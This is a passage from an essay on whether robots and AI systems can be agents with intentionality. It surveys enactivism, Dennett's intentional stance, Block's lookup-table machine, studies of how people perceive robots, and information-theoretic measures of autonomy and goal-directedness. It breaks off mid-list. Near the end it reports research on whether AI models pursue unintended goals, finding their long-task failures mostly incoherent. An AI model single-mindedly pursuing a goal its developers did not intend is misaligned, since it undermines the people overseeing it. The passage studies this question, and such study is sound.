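That may be enough for the cell to have a perspective on simulated food, but it wouldn't help the cup robot much. If engineers ran the cell on the robot's processor and used it to choose which way to walk, the cell's survival would depend on simulated particles, and the cups would still make no difference to it. The engineers could make its food supply depend on delivered cups, but then they would be imposing the connection, as Di Paolo did between lights and neurons.

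### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Stapleton and Froese hold that every genuine agent is biologically embodied. On that view, a future robot that argued with its owner, noticed its own contradictions and refused dangerous orders would not be an agent at all. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that a system might maintain an identity without a metabolism, but they regard it as an open question whether it could do so without physically constructing itself.

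People are also a difficult case for the strict view. A hunger striker intentionally acts against her body's needs. Tomczyk notes that writing a book or voting doesn't directly serve survival either, and attributes such actions to the person rather than the organism. This is sensible, but it means that norms can come from something other than metabolism. If a person's commitments can supply them, the strict view needs another argument to show that a robot's commitments never could.

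Tomczyk also accepts that unconscious processes in a person's body are actions of the organism, although other theories exclude them. These processes presumably include the widening of the pupils in dim light, which Frankfurt used as an example of a movement that the person doesn't perform. Self-maintenance may show that an agent is present, but it doesn't show which of the body's movements are the person's own.

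Tomczyk's main aim is to extend agency to systems that aren't alive as a whole. She argues that when a person and a device continually affect each other during a task, they form a new system that can meet all three conditions: it sets itself apart by the way its parts work together, it is the source of its own activity, and it pursues something of value to itself. An example would be someone steering the cup robot from another room, watching through its cameras and correcting its grip.

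She makes a similar case for groups, which create their own norms through communication. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its parts, and that people can leave it or belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating acts of communication as the group's components, but Mingers replies that people still have to do the communicating.

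Tomczyk concedes that the living parts are what enable these systems to meet the conditions, which makes it hard to say what the device adds. The operator already had a boundary, activity and values before she put on the headset, just as a carpenter has them before she picks up a hammer. Tomczyk also allows observers to draw the system's boundary differently for different purposes. She cites Fred Cummins, who points out that if we count the cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside it. But the individuality condition was supposed to exclude robots because observers choose their boundaries. If observers may also choose the boundaries of these systems, that is no longer a good reason to exclude robots.

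Even on Tomczyk's generous version, the system's agency depends more on the living operator than on how the robot is controlled. If the operator takes off her headset and the robot's planner sends the same commands she would have sent, the cup still arrives at the same moment and in the same condition. But on this version the system is no longer an agent, because it has lost its only living part.

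## Can intentionality be attributed from behaviour alone?

After a month with the cup robot, its owner can usually tell what it will do next. If she leaves a chair in its way, she expects it to walk round, because she assumes it wants to get to the kitchen and can see the chair. She doesn't know what each of its networks does. Dennett thinks that if predictions like hers keep succeeding, the robot has beliefs and desires, because having them is just being predictable in this way. If he is right, we can say that the robot's states are about things without first finding a control centre.

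### Three ways to predict a thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. A thermostat illustrates the difference between them.

Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thermostat's materials and the laws of physics. A metal strip bends as it cools until it closes a circuit. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the device works as its makers intended, so the boiler will come on when the room gets colder than the temperature set on the dial. This is quicker, but it fails if the thermostat is broken. From the intentional stance, the thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer.

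Anyone who understands a thermostat's design can do without the last description. The cup robot is harder to predict. Nobody could forecast its walk to the kitchen by tracing the electrons in its processors. The design stance works for some parts, such as the balance network, which should shift the robot's weight when an arm reaches out. But no engineer chose what the numbers in the planner's code stand for, so even the people who trained it can't read its next step off a blueprint. The intentional stance takes a few seconds:

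1. Treat the robot as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to sense. There is a cup on the counter and a chair in the way.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose. It wants to bring the cup to its owner.
4. Predict that it will do what serves that desire in the light of those beliefs. It will go round the chair.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to treat the system as believing every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a misleading reflection in an oven door.

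This rule can fail when the cup slips. The slip happened in the robot's own hand and mattered to its task, so the robot ought to believe that the cup slipped. But the touch readings never reach the planner. If the planner could speak and the owner asked whether the cup had slipped, the robot might say no while its fingers were still gripping harder. To predict that, the owner would have to switch to the design stance and treat the hand and the planner separately. Divided control can therefore show up in behaviour that the intentional stance fails to predict.

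Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even a little to lightning. He has to exclude something, though, because a lectern could also pass for a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it gave us no new predictions. For him, a true believer is a system whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously".

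The thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen, but they can't really be about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that it is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until controlling room temperature is practically the only one left. Dennett finds no "magic moment" in this series at which real beliefs begin, and he places household robots somewhere between the thermostat and us.

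The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he discusses an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and nothing else. "It wants food" unites them in a way that physiology can't. A thermostat presumably fails this test, since one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch. The cup robot's errands do better, because it might take many routes and use either hand. Its grip response may not pass if a single learned link between touch and finger position accounts for it.

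### Patterns without a matching process

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if belief depends on a strategy for prediction, it might seem to exist only in the observer's interpretation. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles alone. To them, we would be like thermostats. Dennett replied that the Martians could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares. But unless they saw that a different call or a different broker would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

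In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. To illustrate this, he printed rectangles of 900 dots in alternating bands of black and white, and added a different amount of random noise to each. Describing a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing it as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even with a short list of exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so 20 exceptions take about 200. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version.

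Attributing beliefs and desires shortens the description of behaviour in the same way. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and all others go off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of these cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would require calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess game could predict the move by looking for a good one, but might sometimes be wrong.

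Whether this chess player has a control centre depends on the level of description. Each cell responds only to its eight neighbours, so nothing at that level pools information for the whole. The computer that the cells make up presumably does have a part that pools information. The prediction about the chess move doesn't depend on which level is used.

Dennett has a more direct argument that order in behaviour needn't come from matching order inside. He made a second set of striped rectangles without printing any bands. He began with blurred clouds of black dots around five positions. A program then picked thin vertical slits at random, each three dots high, and changed all the dots in a slit to the majority colour. After many repetitions, the clouds had turned into stripes with fairly sharp edges, although no step in the program had drawn an edge. Similarly, many small processes could together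 produce behaviour in a person or a robot that fits a neat set of beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that beliefs must be structures in the brain, much like sentences in an inner language. Dennett suspected in 1981 that some loose version of this was true of people, but he regarded it as something further to discover about brains, not as part of what it means to have beliefs.

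On Dennett's view, intentionality doesn't require a control centre. If we can predict what the cup robot's three networks together make it do by assuming it wants to fetch cups, then it does want to fetch cups. Even Herbert, the can-collecting robot, would have a few simple beliefs and desires, though treating it this way soon leads to wrong predictions. We could correctly expect it to stop searching once it had a can, but not to know where the can had come from.

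A control centre isn't sufficient either. Suppose a processor collected every reading in the robot's body and then chose each movement from the digits of pi. It would direct everything the robot did, but we couldn't predict the robot's movements by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A centre can still help explain why the intentional stance works where it does. For example, if an engineer sent the touch readings to the planner, the robot could give the right answer about the slip.

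Dennett accepts that, on his view, there may be no deeper fact about which of two conflicting interpretations gives a person's real beliefs. Suppose that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman named Ella. Both predict her well, but each is sometimes wrong, on different occasions. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may still be no deeper fact even after one of them has got that prediction right. Many people will find this incredible about Ella, because they think she could know the answer herself.

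This indeterminacy seems less strange in a robot. One observer may say that the cup robot wants its owner to have the cup, and another that it wants to be back at her side holding something. On most errands, both would predict the same behaviour. Dennett would say that an engineer who examined the planner's code to settle the matter was using the design stance, and that her findings might improve predictions without showing what the robot had wanted all along.

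### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends the opposite view, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block's example is a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. The test has a time limit, so there are only finitely many things the judge could type. The machine's programmers write one sensible answer to each possible opening, then one to each possible reply, and so on up to the time limit, which produces an enormous tree of conversations. During the test, the machine just follows the branch that matches what the judge has typed and prints the next entry. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".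 As Grant (2022) puts the argument, the machine uses no intelligence to produce its answers, yet it can pass the test, so passing is not sufficient for intelligence.

This is a serious problem for Dennett because the intentional stance would work perfectly on the machine. If it said it had grown up by the sea, a judge could predict that it would have something to say about beaches, and the programmers would have made sure it did.

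The machine is also a problem for the view that a control centre is sufficient for intentionality. A robot could work the same way if its table listed every possible history of sensor readings with a movement for each. Every reading would help determine which row the robot used, and that one row would determine what the whole body did. It is hard to imagine more centralised control. A defender could object that the table doesn't settle any conflicts, since the programmers settled them all when they filled it in. But then a centre has to work out the right commands itself, not just combine information and issue them.

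*True Believers* doesn't mention Block, but it suggests a reply. Dennett points out that a small increase in what a system has to deal with tends to multiply its internal complexity. Brains are finite, compact and fast, so they can't store a separate entry for every situation and must produce their responses from a more economical set of principles. We can therefore infer a lot about how a system must work from behaviour rich enough to make it a believer. Dennett later dismissed a later variant of Block's machine as a "fantastic being", in a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *GAZP vs. GLUT*.

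A table of memorised replies to every possible conversation would be impractically large. If the judge in a Turing test had only 1,000 things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A robot's table would grow even faster. A single fingertip sensor that reported only "contact" or "no contact", 200 times a second, would produce more than 10⁸¹ possible histories in less than a second and a half. Computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) accepts that memorised answers would not be a sign of intelligence but argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

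Block's objection doesn't require the machine to be buildable, because Dennett said that being predictable from the intentional stance is *all there is* to being a believer, and a claim about what belief is can be wrong about a machine that nobody could build. The lookup table seems to succeed as an objection to that claim, but it does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence of belief. No robot that fits in a kitchen contains such a table, so if a robot copes with enough new situations, we can infer that something in it is producing suitable responses.

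Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If he is right, we could tell this from the machine's behaviour alone.

Block's example is perhaps most useful for showing that the machine's good answers came from its programmers, who understood the judge's questions and thought about what to say. The pattern in the answers is real, but it reflects the programmers' beliefs, as a letter reflects its writer's beliefs.

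The same thing can happen with an ordinary robot. Suppose the owner finds out that a person in another building has been steering her robot by remote control for the past month. Her predictions were good, and there really was someone who could see the chair and wanted to get to the kitchen. She was wrong only about who it was. Dennett could reply that more behaviour would have revealed the truth, since the robot would have stopped if she had blocked its radio signal. But she would then be investigating how the robot is controlled, and relying on behaviour alone was supposed to make that unnecessary.

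### Looking inside without insisting on a brain

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), argues that neither an architectural nor a behavioural approach is enough by itself. The architectural approach resembles physiology, in that researchers start with creatures that everyone accepts as agents, find out what gives them the capacity to act, and look for something similar elsewhere. Wong puts very different theories in this group, including those that require reasoning, central control or a self-maintaining body. The behavioural approach is more like fieldwork on an unknown species, which researchers can at first only watch and interact with.

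Architectural tests tend to favour familiar designs, because most of them derive from human reasoning or the animal nervous system. Wong asks what reason we have to think that a more distributed design couldn't support agency. Behavioural tests are too permissive, because people see agency where there is none. They can also be too narrow. The Turing test requires a machine to talk like a person, although many agents can't talk at all.

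Wong also distinguishes the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether a particular movement was something it did. The second question arises only if the system is an agent. People are often surer about the first. They may have no doubt that a cat is an agent but be unable to say whether it meant to knock a vase over. With the cup robot, both are in doubt, so we can't learn much from analysing its grip until we have some idea of what else it can do.

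Wong's test case is ChatGPT. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people, yet many researchers still doubted that it was intelligent or an agent. Wong thinks they doubted it because the model did poorly on more specific tests, such as the abstract visual puzzles known as ARC, and because nobody understood how its architecture produced its impressive answers. The first reason is now weaker, because later models have done much better on the first version of the puzzles. Researchers who still doubt that such models are agents must now rely more on the second reason or find harder tests.

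Wong argues that behaviour isn't enough, because if a system met even strict behavioural criteria but turned out to have no plausible architectural basis for agency, we would surely withdraw the attribution. This is convincing for Block's machine and for a robot with a hidden operator, but less convincing for a robot whose internal design is merely unfamiliar. If "plausible" means "similar to the agents we know", the argument is again biased towards familiar designs.

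The combined approach works better if we look inside the agent for specific things that would explain its behaviour without attributing intentionality to it. The cup robot, for example, might be replaying a recording or carrying out somebody else's decisions. If it is doing neither and still copes with new kitchens, new cups and moved furniture, its lack of a single centre is no further reason to deny that the pattern in its behaviour is its own. Its failure to report the slip would be a reason to credit it with fewer or less unified beliefs.

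### What people see in triangles and robots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. They asked 34 of the students to write down what had happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, nearly always people, and often told a story in which the larger triangle was a bully.

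Wong cites this experiment as evidence that we over-attribute agency. It does show that people use the language of agency with little prompting. But the students presumably knew that the triangles weren't really bullying anyone, and they were describing a film that Heider and Simmel had made to look like a story. What people say about a robot may likewise reflect a convenient way of talking more than what they believe.

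In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure people's attitudes towards robots more directly with the InStance test, a set of 34 short picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. Each story comes with two explanations of what the robot did, one mechanical and one in terms of its mental states, and participants move a slider towards the one they prefer. On a scale from 0 for entirely mechanical to 100 for entirely mental, 106 participants averaged about 41, a slight preference for the mechanical explanations. They favoured mental explanations more for some stories than for others.

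One difficulty with the slider is that it presents the two explanations as rivals. Someone who thinks the cup robot gripped harder both because the cup was slipping and because the robot's fingertip readings changed has no clear way to answer. A score near the middle could mean that she accepts both explanations, is unsure, or finds neither convincing.

People's backgrounds also affect their answers. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) describes a study by Roselli and others in which people whose work requires them to think about other minds, such as psychotherapists, attributed intentionality to robots more often than roboticists did. Roboticists know how robots work, so they would be better at spotting a recording or a remote operator. That doesn't make their answers about intentionality right, because even complete knowledge of a robot's circuits wouldn't establish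 which theory of meaning is true.

In a 2019 study by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, participants read descriptions of behaviours performed by either a person or a robot and explained in their own words why the agent had done them. De Graaf and Malle then examined whether people gave reasons, such as what the agent believed or wanted, or other kinds of causes. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, though at slightly different rates. Since they only read about the robots, nothing in a robot's face or movements could have misled them. They may have had no other way to answer, because "Why did the robot go to the kitchen?" is already a question about reasons, and someone who has never studied robotics can hardly answer by describing the robot's networks.

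In 2022 Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke published a systematic review of 155 studies of how people attribute mental states to robots. People generally attributed more to humans than to robots, and more to robots than to computers. The size of these differences seemed to depend on whether the machine behaved in a socially interactive way. The attributions also varied with a person's age and motivation and with a robot's appearance and behaviour. Questionnaire answers didn't always agree with less direct evidence, such as brain activity or how people behaved around the robot. For example, someone can answer that a robot has no mind but still treat it as if it had one. This is partly why the studies often conflicted.

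### Would you take a cookie from this robot?

Lebrun and colleagues therefore looked at people's choice to accept or refuse an offer. Earlier research had found that people are less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger if he also offers to pay them to eat it, apparently because they suspect a catch. If people think of a robot as a mere machine, an offer of payment from it shouldn't make them suspicious.

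The experiment used Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, and a young man in casual clothes. Each said that there were cookies left over from a meal with friends and offered one, either free or with two dollars for eating it. In the online version, 466 Americans saw a picture and said what they would do. In the other version, 224 people at a university in New Zealand met the man or the robot without knowing that they were in a study. The published statistical model gives these acceptance rates:

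| Who made the offer | Cookie only | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Man in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Robot in person | 61% | 30% |

The money put people off in every case, including when the offer came from a robot. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people can treat robots as social agents with hidden intentions. This is better evidence than a rating on a slider, because the people at the university were deciding whether to eat something.

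It is less clear whose intentions the participants suspected. Someone who meets a robot handing out money may well wonder who sent it. At the university, an experimenter sat a few metres away with his back to the robot, pretending to study while he controlled what it said and did. The offer served the researchers' hidden purpose, so participants were justified in suspecting that somebody was up to something, but not that the robot itself was. Either suspicion would have led them to refuse the cookie. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could tell participants that the robot had chosen to offer the money without instructions from anyone, and see whether they were still suspicious.

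### One assistant in several bodies

People also have to decide what they are attributing a mind to. A robot's body usually settles this, but a software assistant can speak through different machines at different times. In 2019 Michal Luria and colleagues asked people to act out scenes with assistants that could move from one body to another or share a body with a second assistant. Participants were generally comfortable with an assistant that changed bodies. This suggests that they could see themselves as dealing with the character rather than the machine.

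Several robots can also present themselves as one. A 2022 study by Alexandra Bejarano, Tom Williams and others found that the way a group of robots presents itself affects how people think its minds and bodies are matched. But an engineer could give ten robots the same voice and name even if each had its own planner and memory, or give ten different names to robots that shared a single planner. In either case, the way the robots presented themselves would not be good evidence of how many agents there were.

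Williams and colleagues proposed in 2021 that people can trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees, and their experiment supported this. If a named assistant makes a mistake in one body, people may distrust the assistant in other bodies too, or distrust that body whichever assistant is using it.

Both reactions could be reasonable, depending on what caused the mistake. Suppose a robot drops a cup, and the assistant controlling it then moves to a second robot. If a worn fingertip sensor was to blame, the owner has no reason to doubt the assistant in its new body, but she should be wary of the old one. If the planner misclassified a wet cup as dry, the assistant may repeat the error in every body it controls. The voice will sound equally familiar in either case, so to know what to distrust, she has to find out which part caused the mistake and whether the second robot shares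 that part.

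## Can unity of control and directedness at goals be measured?

Suppose a robot's left and right motors always switch on and off together. One planner might be driving both, one motor might be copying the other, or both might be responding to the same lamp. Researchers have proposed formulas that help tell these cases apart, and others that score how well a system's behaviour serves a goal. These formulas could let us compare robots without first agreeing on what a self or a belief is.

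### Two motors and a light

Most of the formulas for unity come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It measures uncertainty in bits, and calls the uncertainty about a variable its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

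I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Suppose a robot has two motor modules that each output 0 or 1 every second, and it sits next to a light that is on at random half the time. Both modules might copy the light. Both might copy a random "plan bit" that a planner inside the robot produces independently of the light. Or the left module might produce its own random bit, and the right module might copy it.

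| Wiring | Information the modules share | Information they share once the light is known | Right module's output when the left is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the light | 1 bit | 0 bits | Follows the light |
| Both copy the plan bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Follows the plan bit |
| Right copies left | 1 bit | 1 bit | Stays at 0 |

In all three wirings, each module's output on its own is as unpredictable as a coin flip, but either output reveals the other, so the modules share 1 bit of information. If both modules copy the light, someone who sees the light already knows both outputs and learns nothing more about one module by looking at the other. In the other two wirings, seeing the light doesn't help her predict the outputs, so the modules still share the full bit.

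That bit of shared information is evidence that something inside the robot coordinates the modules, but not that the robot has a centre, because the amount is the same whether a planner directs both modules or one module follows the other. An engineer can tell these cases apart by disabling the left module so that it always outputs 0. The right module will carry on as before if both were copying the plan bit, but will get stuck at 0 if it was copying the left module. She could also record the plan bit and check whether the modules still share information once its value is known, but only if she already knows about the planner.

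Even the planner in this example isn't a control centre in the functional sense, since it pools no information. Modules can also be coordinated without sharing information. If both motors output 1 all day to hold a tray level, their mutual information is 0, because neither output is ever uncertain.

### How far does a system determine its own future?

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues applied conditional mutual information to a whole system over time. If V is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment and m is the number of past steps considered, their measure is

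Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state when she has watched only its surroundings. The second is her uncertainty when she also knows the system's previous state. The difference is how much knowing that previous state reduces her uncertainty.

A weathercock that turns with the wind scores 0, because the wind alone predicts where it will point. A robot that chooses every movement at random also scores 0, because its past movements don't help predict the next one and the two terms are equal. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls the two requirements behind these results non-heteronomy, meaning that the environment's history doesn't determine the system, and self-determination.

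But some very simple devices score well. Suppose that pressing a button toggles a lamp, and that somebody presses the button at random in half of all seconds. We can tell whether the lamp is on now only if we know its previous state as well as the recent presses. Because the lamp remembers this one thing about its past, it scores a full bit of autonomy. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory.

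The measure works well only if the system can't influence its environment. If the cup robot pushes a chair aside, the chair's new position becomes part of the environment's history, and the formula then subtracts the robot's own influence. For a system with full control over its surroundings, *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment and using the mutual information between the system's successive states, A\* = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₋₁). Most robots fall between these extremes, so it is unclear whether the robot or its environment caused a given correlation. A causal version of the measure can resolve this if researchers know how the parts interact.

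The lamp is still a problem, because its next state depends on its present state and the button together. Neither alone helps predict the next state, so the lamp's A\* is 0 although its Aₘ is 1. Asking how much of the result is due to the lamp and how much to the person pressing the button may be like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

### Ninety-seven small brains

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) tested whether measures like these reflect how a system is organised or only what it does. Albantakis evolved simulated agents that had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. Each agent had at most four hidden units between its sensors and motors. In the easiest version of the task, the symbols had fixed meanings. In two harder versions, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so agents benefited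 from finding out and remembering which symbol meant left.

Of 150 evolutionary runs, 97 ended with an agent that completed all its paths. Wiring varied among the successful agents. In some, hidden units influenced one another in loops, while in others signals between units went only one way.

Aₘ was close to 0 on the easy task and about 1 bit on the harder ones, and it hardly varied among agents doing the same task. That bit was probably the memory of what the symbols meant. So in this experiment the measure depended mainly on what the task required and very little on the agents' wiring. For the causal version, Albantakis set each network to every possible state instead of only observing it at work. This version varied much more among equally successful agents.

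She also calculated how much the hidden units, as opposed to the sensors, contributed to the direct causes of each movement. Their contribution also varied widely, but it didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Which of two agents ranked higher could therefore depend on the measure the researcher used.

One of the measures, Φ, comes from integrated information theory and is meant to capture how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. It is always 0 if signals pass through the parts in only one direction. In the cup robot, the planner sends codes down to the movement network, but nothing comes back except through the cameras. If Φ were calculated from a diagram of the three networks, the robot as a whole would therefore score 0, although two units that merely kept switching each other on and off could score higher. Φ may measure one kind of unity,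 but not the hierarchical control that lets the robot carry a cup across a kitchen.

### Where does the robot end?

To use Aₘ, a researcher must first decide what belongs to the system. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, hope to discover this from data. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future, with or without a skin or a membrane. If S is the state of a candidate individual at step n and E is the state of everything else, they distinguish these quantities:

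| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal individuality | A\* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) | How well the system's state predicts its next state |
| Colonial individuality | A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ \| Eₙ) | How much the system's state adds for someone who knows the environment |
| Environmental determination | nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ \| Sₙ) | How much the environment adds for someone who knows the system |

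An organism that is well adapted to its surroundings has a high A\* because it already carries information about them. A colony of microbes that depends on constant exchange with its surroundings is easier to detect with A. These quantities all come in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals. A robot's movement network could be an individual inside a larger one, and two robots that share a planner might together form another individual.

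To find individuals, researchers would try different boundaries and compare the results. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and its environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. Faster computers would make it easier to compare this many divisions, but they wouldn't change the fact that neither A\* nor A ever falls when the system gets bigger. For example, suppose we count the kitchen clock as part of the cup robot and check both once an hour. The clock's present reading predicts its next one perfectly, so A\* rises by log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, although the clock has nothing to do with the robot.

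Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't locate precise boundaries and say that doing so would require a penalty for size. But whoever sets that penalty helps decide where the robot ends. The Santa Fe Institute quotes Krakauer as saying that what we find "depends on what the observer is capable of seeing". Enactivists excluded robots from agency because observers draw the robots' boundaries. These measures still depend on the observer's choices, though they make those choices explicit.

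Copies also make controllers hard to count. Figure's two bedroom robots had identical network weights, and *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) argues that information alone cannot distinguish two exact copies. It therefore defines separation through interventions. If an engineer altered the weights in one robot, the other would go on making the bed as before, which is a good reason to count two controllers.

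Information theory applies equally to cells, colonies and robots because it doesn't depend on what they are made of. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) admit in an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* that this generality "forfeits mechanism". A robot with a planner could score highly, but so could one like Herbert, the can-collecting robot, whose behaviours coordinated without a planner.

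### Scoring goals

A unified system needn't have goals. A robot that moved according to the digits of pi could have a perfectly unified controller. Several groups have therefore tried to measure goal-directedness separately, beginning by making Dennett's intentional stance more exact.

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" description states what the system is trying to achieve and works out its behaviour from that. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the system is an agent:

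odds after watching = odds before × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Suppose the cup robot makes ten left-or-right choices on its way through the furniture, and the description "it is trying to reach the kitchen" gives each choice it makes a probability of 90%. One list of ten turns would match the choices perfectly, but an observer with no reason to prefer any of the 1,024 possible lists must spread her confidence equally over them, which gives each choice a probability of 50%. The agent description therefore makes the ten choices 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times more probable. Even if she initially thought the robot was 99 times more likely to be a device than an agent, she should now put the chance that it is an agent at about 78%.

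Her answer depends on where she started and which goals and devices she considered. Her only evidence about a system is its behaviour, so Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, would get the same score as a person who gave the same replies.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese on a slippery floor. If the floor changed so that the mouse's usual steps no longer took it to the cheese, the mouse would step differently.

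An engineer could try this test on the cup robot by swapping two wires so that the command for turning left made it turn right. If the robot learned to steer again, it would pass. If it kept walking into the counter until somebody retrained it, the network alone would fail, although the network together with its training process might pass. That would make it hard to say whether the robot in the kitchen is an agent, because the training may have ended months ago and elsewhere.

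Matt MacDermott and colleagues turn goal-directedness into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. For a single choice among k options, the idea comes to

score = average of log₂ p(choice | goal) − log₂ (1/k)

The prediction p assumes a chooser that achieves the goal as well as the system does but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. Suppose the robot must choose between two doors, and only one leads to the kitchen. If it always picks that door, the goal of reaching the kitchen scores 1 bit. If it picks that door nine times out of ten, the score is 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, 0. Dennett's lectern, whose supposed goal is to stay where it is, scores 0 because it has only one option.

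The score is relative to a goal or set of goals that the researcher supplies. "Reach the kitchen" and "reach the room with the cup" get the same score as long as the cup stays in the kitchen. Systems with more options can score higher. A heating controller that always heats the coldest of four rooms scores 2 bits per decision, twice the robot's maximum at the doors.

For judging responsibility, it may matter more whether a system aimed at one particular outcome, such as an accident. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures, agency and the intention quotient. Agency is the gap between the highest and lowest chance of the outcome that the system could have brought about. The intention quotient is where the chance from its actual behaviour falls within that gap, from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. If a robot's most careless way of carrying a cup had a 45% chance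 of breaking it and its most careful way had a 5% chance, its agency over the breakage was 0.4. If the way it actually carried the cup had a 15% chance, its intention quotient was 0.25. A high quotient is evidence of intention, but a clumsy robot could also get one without having any state about breakages.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system's mistakes can also be evidence about its goals. A robot that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing a goal that nobody meant it to have, but it is harder to attribute any goal to a robot if its mistakes are different each time.

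Suppose two robots each try four times to put a cup on a mark. One leaves it 3, 5, 3 and 5 centimetres to the left. The other leaves it 3 and 5 centimetres to the left, then 3 and 5 centimetres to the right. Their average squared error is the same:

average squared error = bias² + variance = 17

Bias is the average miss, and variance measures the scatter around it. The first robot has a bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so only about 6% of its error is inconsistent. The second has no bias, so all of its error is inconsistent.

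In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues applied this kind of split to AI models from 2025 by giving them the same tasks repeatedly. They call the inconsistent share of the error "incoherence". This share grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several experiments they were less coherent.

This counts against the idea that those models single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal, at least when they fail on long tasks. But a consistent error needn't come from a goal. A badly calibrated camera could make the first robot miss to the left every time, even if it was aiming at the mark. The inconsistent robot may have a goal too, since a person with shaky hands can aim at a mark and still miss on both sides.

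### An intentionality score

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader score, the Functional Intentionality Test, to help decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. An evaluator rates its behaviour from 0 to 4 for purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C), and takes the average:
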